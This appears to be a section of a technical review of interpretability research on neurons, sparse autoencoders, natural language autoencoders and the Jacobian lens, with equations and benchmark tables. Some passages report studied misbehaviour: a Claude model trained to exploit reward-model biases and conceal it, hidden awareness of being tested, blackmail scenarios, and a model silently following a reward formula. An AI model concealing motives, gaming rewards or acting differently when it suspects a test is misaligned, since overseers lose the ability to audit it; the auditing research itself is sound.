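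### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest share of neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

In every family of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is

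$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

times as high. The other families showed the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

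The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons in each layer for a single token. A *Llama Scope* dictionary uses about 50 features at one place in the model, partly because it leaves some information out. Even allowing for that, explaining everything a large model does on one token would require reading far more neurons than features.

This result is compatible with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because those circuits had to explain only one choice between two verbs. Most of what a model computes on a token is irrelevant to any particular question about it. Together, the two results suggest that neurons work better for answering narrow questions than for fully describing a model's computation.

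The study also found that Goodfire's choice of model made neurons look sparser. Goodfire left the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token, untouched. With that block included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough, which is still a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models required.

Mixture-of-experts models can make neurons look more selective for another reason. The router sends each expert only certain tokens, so the expert's neurons can't respond to the rest. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the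 choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

None of this tests the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because a neuron can be easy to understand and still be one of hundreds of thousands that the model needs. inneratom-ai planned a separate labelling study to test that claim.

### Superposition between the blocks

MLP neurons could be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The argument applies to well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

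One reason is that the residual stream is much more crowded. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, and all of them write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output directions have to overlap, whereas each neuron has its own activation value.

Another reason is noise. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4{,}096} = 1/64$. If $k$ other concepts are present at equal strength, their random interference with any one concept has a typical size of

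$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{64}$$

which is 0.11 for 50 concepts and 0.49 for 1,000. A nonlinear step can filter out the smaller amount, but the larger one is half the size of a real signal. Linsefors argues that superposition in both the stream and the neurons would cause too much noise, and that the machinery for correcting it probably wouldn't be worth the cost. The last argument is empirical. VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the neurons were storing many extra concepts, one would expect more.

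If Linsefors is right, the case for learned features depends on where in the model they are. Transcoders replace MLP blocks, whose neurons could often be read directly instead. SAEs on the residual stream would still be useful, because the stream has no natural units like neurons to read. Most of the Claude and Llama dictionaries that researchers have studied closely are residual-stream SAEs.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) take a position between the two camps. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron into several directions using only the model's weights, with no text and no dictionary. It scores how strongly a direction promotes each word in the vocabulary and looks for directions that single out a few words. The measure of this is kurtosis. For scores $z_i$ on $V$ words, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it is

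$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} z_i^4$$

The kurtosis is 3 if the scores follow a bell curve, and about 98 if one word out of 100 has a score of 1 and the rest have 0. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons with a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, so ROTATE rotates a neuron's weights to maximize kurtosis. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A method like this is useful only if many neurons contain more than one readable direction, which conflicts somewhat with the idea that neurons are already clean. But a neuron's directions could also be related parts of one job, such as one direction for the *Titanic* and another for other voyages.

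### The evidence from Llama and from Claude

The most direct evidence that neurons can make up a circuit comes from Llama. Arora and colleagues' grammar and state-capital experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, as did the study that traced addition to 28 neurons. The "John" neuron is also from a Llama model. These results show that researchers can find and steer meaningful neurons in Llama, at least on short prompts with a definite answer.

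Goodfire's broader claims are based on models other than Llama. Its 90% estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, with similar preliminary results for larger models such as Kimi K3, and its sparsity figures come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The 23-model study didn't include Llama either, but its dense models close to Llama-3.1-8B in size give a rough idea of what to expect. OLMo 7B needed 105,000 neurons per token and Granite 8B needed 170,000. A number in that range would be 23–37% of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons, several times the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for Qwen's experts.

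None of these studies examined Claude. Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic but used open-weight models. Anthropic had earlier compared neurons with learned features in its own models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that most features had no closely matching neuron and that features were easier to interpret than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues later compared neurons with transcoders for tracing circuits. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team selected neurons by how active they were and didn't report the results of simply replacing the transcoder with neurons in the tracing method. Neither comparison shows how readable Claude's neurons would be if researchers selected them by their effect on the answer.

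## Describing activations in words, in Claude and in Llama

Features and neurons both give researchers a list of active items. A label such as "Texas" explains one item, but someone still has to work out what a hundred of them mean together. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 turn an activation directly into words. Their output is much easier to read but harder to check, because a fluent description can be wrong.

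### Asking a model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input in place of a word and ask, for example, "What language is this text in?" Training requires questions with known answers. For instance, if a user has told an assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, researchers can take an activation from later in the chat and train the oracle to name the topic.

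In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% and that the oracles confidently invented answers. A question can also suggest its own answer, and researchers can ask only about things they already suspect.

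### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main subject of the same work is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no questions. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
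- The *reconstructor* receives only the description. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a learned linear map that turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

For an activation $\mathbf{h}$, scaled to length 1, and a description $z$ from the verbalizer, training minimizes the average of

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

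where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input token. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

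Reinforcement learning then improves both parts. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. Suppose four descriptions give errors of 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22. The average is 0.25, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm start. The finished NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

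### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending.

To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector:

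$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad \mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The subtraction cancels reconstruction errors that the two versions share. With a large enough $\alpha$, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

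A vector built from the word "mouse" may only promote that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations and steered with the difference between the vectors built from the two versions. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no number. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

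### Language switching and hidden suspicion of tests

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Descriptions for four other transcripts also named the eventual language early and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had English translations of the prompts but untranslated responses, and they found such examples. An activation oracle could have confirmed the idea only if someone had thought to ask it about Russian.

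The researchers also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Claude did not express. In the blackmail scenario, one description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude never raised the possibility in its written reasoning. To measure this more broadly, they sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of their descriptions referred to a test.

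Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of Claude's responses in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion in that test. It reports the same signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

These percentages are hard to take literally because a response counts as flagged if the description of any one of 50 tokens is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of responses, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests fewer errors than that, but test prompts may contain more misleading wording. Changes in the rate are better evidence. The rate rose when the researchers steered Opus towards evaluation awareness and fell when they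 steered away from it. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all eleven. On the blackmail test, though, fewer responses were flagged from the NLA's descriptions than from Claude's own written reasoning, partly because the randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage.

### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these biases from made-up documents describing an Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less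 than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same general text revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have already known about the fictional study. A mention of the study therefore doesn't prove that the activation contained it. However, an NLA for a later layer never mentioned reward models, and earlier research had found no feature for reward-model bias there either, which suggests that the mentions do reflect the activations. Running the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct check.

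### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference wasn't reliable enough to check a single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

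The training goal can't rule such errors out. Let $\pi$ be any reversible way of rewriting descriptions, such as swapping "king" and "recipe" everywhere. Then

$$\big(\text{AR}\circ\pi^{-1}\big)\big(\pi(z)\big) = \text{AR}(z)$$

A verbalizer that applies the swap and a reconstructor that reverses it have the same error as the original pair, even though half the verbalizer's statements about kings may now be nonsense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point in philosophical terms, arguing that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does.

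*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with altered warm starts. An NLA that began with entirely implausible summaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal ones, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Sensible descriptions therefore depend in large part on the warm start, which consists of Claude's guesses.

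A milder version of the problem is a private code, in which the verbalizer's word choice carries extra information that only its own reconstructor has learned to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one in Claude's NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for private codes by giving the descriptions to an independently trained reconstructor. Neither test would detect a false statement whose meaning is preserved in paraphrase.

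### The NLAs for Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code along with NLAs for four open models. kitft's collection *NLA Models*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists them:

| Model | Layer | Depth in the model | Verbalizer | Reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 66% | 71 billion parameters | 47 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 66% | 27 billion | 19 billion |
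| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 67% | 12 billion | 8 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 71% | 8 billion | 5 billion |

The Llama NLA explains 80% of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on, according to Featherless' *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026). For the larger Gemma model, reinforcement learning raised the figure from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Half of the activations used in reinforcement learning came from chats, whereas the Claude NLAs used mostly ordinary text.

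Outsiders have confirmed that the method reconstructs activations. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a score of 0.712 for the public NLAs on held-out text. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder trained a new NLA whose score rose from 53% to about 78%. But the experiment with implausible summaries shows that a high score is weak evidence of accuracy.

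The best test of whether NLAs are useful on an open model is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), though it isn't fully independent because Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to classify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the prompt, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions therefore contained true information that was in Qwen's activations but that it couldn't report when prompted. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model may gain less from the descriptions.

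Every test score rose over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's period and for revealing silent mathematical reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruct the activation may replace details useful to an auditor.

They also tried several changes to the method. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one made it better at detecting concepts injected into an early layer. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. None of the changes helped much with determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related finding that researchers using NLAs and the transcript were no better at predicting whether changing a prompt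 would change the model's behaviour than those using the transcript alone.

No one seems to have published a repeat on Llama of the rhyme edit, the evaluation-awareness experiments or the search for a hidden motive. People have used NLAs on Llama, though. PulseAugur's *Llama 70B evaluations show context matters more than adversarial training*, a machine-written news summary, describes an analysis of fine-tuned versions, but its results concern how to design evaluations. The Llama NLA is available for anyone to test, but the strongest evidence that NLAs are informative comes from Claude and Qwen.

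### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, describes an activation with a ranked list of words instead of a paragraph. It estimates which words the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and researchers have since used it to interpret Llama's neurons.

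Like attribution graphs, the lens uses Jacobians. Here each one is a matrix that maps a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ to the resulting change in the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The lens averages these matrices over many tokens and about a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

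The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final activation into a score for each token. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to activations from the middle layers, which implicitly assumes that directions mean the same thing throughout the model.

The averaging separates a concept from what the model happens to do with it in one context. Suppose a direction for spiders has these invented effects on the scores of two words:

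| Context | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| How many legs does it have? | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| What made this web? | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Name an arachnid | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A Jacobian from the first prompt alone would rank "eight" above "spider", but the average ranks "spider" first, which describes the direction better.

### What the lens found in Claude

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in its middle-layer readout, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% for Haiku 4.5.

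The researchers call the part of an activation that a few lens directions can describe the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance, with about 25 directions active at once, but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. They estimated the direction of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the outside part changed it 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

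Removing the strongest J-space directions brought performance on multi-step reasoning close to zero but barely affected multiple-choice answers and sentiment classification. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" proposed by a neuroscience theory, a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Much of what a model computes never appears in the J-lens readout. While Sonnet 4.5 was wrapping lines of text, the readout contained no numbers, and swapping counts in the J-space did not change the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, the count was in its J-space, and swapping it changed the answer. The J-lens alone would therefore not have revealed the counting mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues found using features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

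The lens can also help with audits. In the misaligned Haiku model, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even for unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared in a normal model, and the logit lens didn't show them in the misaligned one. In the blackmail scenario, removing directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

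### Repeating the work on Qwen, and the J++ lens

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, doubts that the blackmail result isolates awareness of being tested. Removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing words such as "fake", which would change the rest of its reasoning. He makes this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which Anthropic commissioned.

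Nanda and two junior researchers also tested the lens on Qwen3.6-27B. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking of, and the multilingual results replicated. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the setup. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris had overlapping directions. Nanda still considers the main claims replicated, but the evidence that intermediate steps cause the answer is clearly stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

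In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version called the J++ lens. Some tokens give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil a plain average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian $J_c$ for each group $c$, and combines them with learned weights:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c w_c\,J_c$$

The weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. The method also changes how it calculates the Jacobians and filters out meaningless tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens without other changes. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably. There is a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

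### Comparing the descriptions with SAEs

| | SAE | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Concepts with a learned feature | Anything the verbalizer can put into words | Concepts that match a single token |
| Preparation | Train a small network | Train two large models | Average Jacobians, with no training |
| Reading one activation | A few matrix operations | Generate about 500 tokens | A few matrix operations |
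| Output | Features that need labels | Paragraphs | A ranked list of words |
| Typical error | A wrong or vague label | Invented details | Stray or ambiguous words |

The variance a method explains is a poor guide to its coverage. The J-space captures less than a tenth of the variance but includes many of the concepts Claude reasons with, whereas much of what an SAE captures concerns grammar and formatting. An NLA can express relationships that a list can't, such as that a user writes in English but seems to be Russian. But its descriptions, unlike features, can't be traced to particular parts of the activation.

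An NLA needs much more computation than a J-lens. To describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript, an NLA would have to write about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this by describing the average of several neighbouring activations. This worked for fabrications that lasted several sentences, but it hid a secret word that was prominent at only one point. Building a J-lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in an activation. Nanda says ten short prompts are enough, which for Llama-3.1-8B would mean about 41,000 passes, far less computation than training an NLA.

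False descriptions are also harder to catch with an NLA than with an SAE. An SAE feature has the same label wherever it activates, so researchers can test that label on thousands of passages. An NLA generates a new description each time, so one accurate description doesn't guarantee that the next will be accurate. The J-lens output leaves less scope for fabrication, but readers can still read a made-up explanation into it. The word "reward", for instance, could refer to training or to a prize.

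Anthropic also gave an auditing agent each kind of tool. Nanda describes the J-lens as moderately better than SAEs and about as good as NLAs in some settings, but much worse on language switching and reward hacking. The correct answers in that comparison depended partly on NLAs, so the results could have been biased in favour of NLAs. Llama 3.3 70B would suit an outside comparison because Neuronpedia hosts Goodfire's SAE for layer 50, only three layers before the one the public NLA describes.

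## How well the features work for steering, detection and auditing

Training a dictionary of SAE features takes a lot of compute, and many tasks have alternatives that take less, such as writing a prompt, averaging activations or training a simple classifier. In 2025 researchers began to compare SAE features with these alternatives systematically. Most of the tests used Google's Gemma 2 models, some used Llama, and only a few involved Claude.

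### Steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a chat model include a given concept in its answers. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of *Gemma Scope* features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. Methods that need training data got 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

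The researchers then gave the steered models ordinary instructions. They tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and scored the answers to the other half. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

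An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero for anything gets 0.

AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The measure is the AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
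| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Average with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

An answer without a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers got a zero for something.

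Wu and colleagues think that poor labels explain part of this. When they used training examples instead of labels to find the best feature for each concept, detection improved a lot, though only to about the level of a classifier that counts words. Steering did not improve at all. A direction that is good for detecting a concept can evidently be bad for steering the model toward it. The linear classifier is a more extreme example, since it was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering.

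Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, chose features by their effect on the output instead. They strengthened a feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and checked whether the words the feature's direction promotes became likely to come next. One layer 8 feature in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" but scored almost zero on this test, and strengthening it made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent text about hair. High scores were rare in the first half of the model's layers.

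On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA scored about 0.6 at both layers and prompting about 1.07. Filtering therefore multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their result with AxBench's original scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which their setup beat before any filtering. Even the smaller gains may be overstated, because each concept in AxBench comes from one feature. Dropping a feature presumably drops its concept from the average, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts.

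Another approach is to improve the features' labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but still trailed prompting. Their method starts with the features and looks for concepts that match them, so it may not help someone who already has a particular concept in mind. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for confirming what a feature represents than for use in a product.

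Steering may also work better with several features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the best set for steering, and proposes adding related features from feature splitting. This fits Goodfire's experience with Llama, where preventing a behaviour often meant turning down several near-duplicate features.

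AxBench and the first two replies to it tested only Gemma 2, so their numbers don't apply directly to Claude or Llama. Prompting also has an unfair advantage on a benchmark like this, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. It is less useful against a behaviour such as evaluation awareness, because the model may still treat the situation as a test when the prompt says otherwise. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in some tests because it recognized them as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8% after Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

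### Detecting concepts and harmful requests

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to flag dangerous requests. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, while an SAE probe uses a small set of features. The smaller set of inputs should, in principle, make the SAE probe less likely to learn accidental patterns when training data are scarce or unreliable.

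Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Their main results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they replicated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B with the *Llama Scope* autoencoders.

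One test of whether SAE probes are useful compares two hypothetical researchers. The first can choose among five ordinary kinds of probe, and the second can also choose SAE probes. Each picks the probe that does best on validation data and then applies it to new data. With plenty of training data, the second researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first. SAE probes also didn't help when there were as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with an ordinary probe, they didn't help with mislabelled data either.

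The features often did worse when the new text differed from the training text. One Gemma feature, which an automatic label described as mentions of living rooms, identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all, a limitation its label did not mention.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the same approach on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token, and once they could use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways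 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in the project, with promising results for SAEs disappearing whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognize requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They then tested the probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks and on harmless requests that look harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of about 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

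It isn't clear why the features failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the SAE may have missed some of those concepts. The accidental patterns in the data may also have their own features, so using a small set of features would not protect against them. Smith and colleagues found that the SAE loses relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did almost as well as one trained on the real activation when the test prompts resembled the training data, but its AUC was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts.

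SAEs were more helpful for finding faults in the data. One of the best features for separating harmless prompts from harmful ones was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the dataset before training any probes, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other datasets with SAEs, but could also find them by reading the text that most activated an ordinary probe.

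These negative results have some exceptions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions a study in which SAE features made better classifiers for personal information, although not on English text alone. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that did much better than an ordinary probe on mislabelled sentences. The individual neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested had a similar record to SAE features, usually doing worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

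### What the reconstruction loses

The information an SAE leaves out also affects the model's predictions. Researchers often report how much of the damage from deleting an activation the SAE's reconstruction avoids. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 2, deleting the activation raises it to 11, and using the reconstruction instead raises it to 2.162. The reconstruction has avoided

$$\frac{11 - 2.162}{11 - 2} = 98.2\%$$

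of the damage. That sounds excellent, but mostly because deleting the activation ruins the model.

Gao and colleagues suggested comparing the result with a weaker model instead. The question then is how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach a loss of 2.162. In a well-known scaling curve that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute. On that curve, the equivalent share of the original compute is

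$$\left(\frac{2}{2.162}\right)^{1/0.05} = 0.925^{20} \approx 0.21$$

so the model now predicts text about as well as one trained with a fifth of the compute. The two figures are so different because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. On this curve, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12% higher.

*Llama Scope* reported the rise of 0.162 for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, but the other losses are invented, so this isn't a measurement of Llama. Later scaling curves include a minimum loss that training can't remove. The same rise would correspond to an even larger cut in compute for a model already close to that minimum. The same 98.2% corresponded to only 10% of the compute for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary.

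Reconstruction error matters less for steering, because researchers usually add it back before running the later layers. It matters more when they claim that the features explain what the model is doing. Some of the error consists of concepts that the SAE is too small to include, since larger SAEs learn concepts that smaller ones miss.

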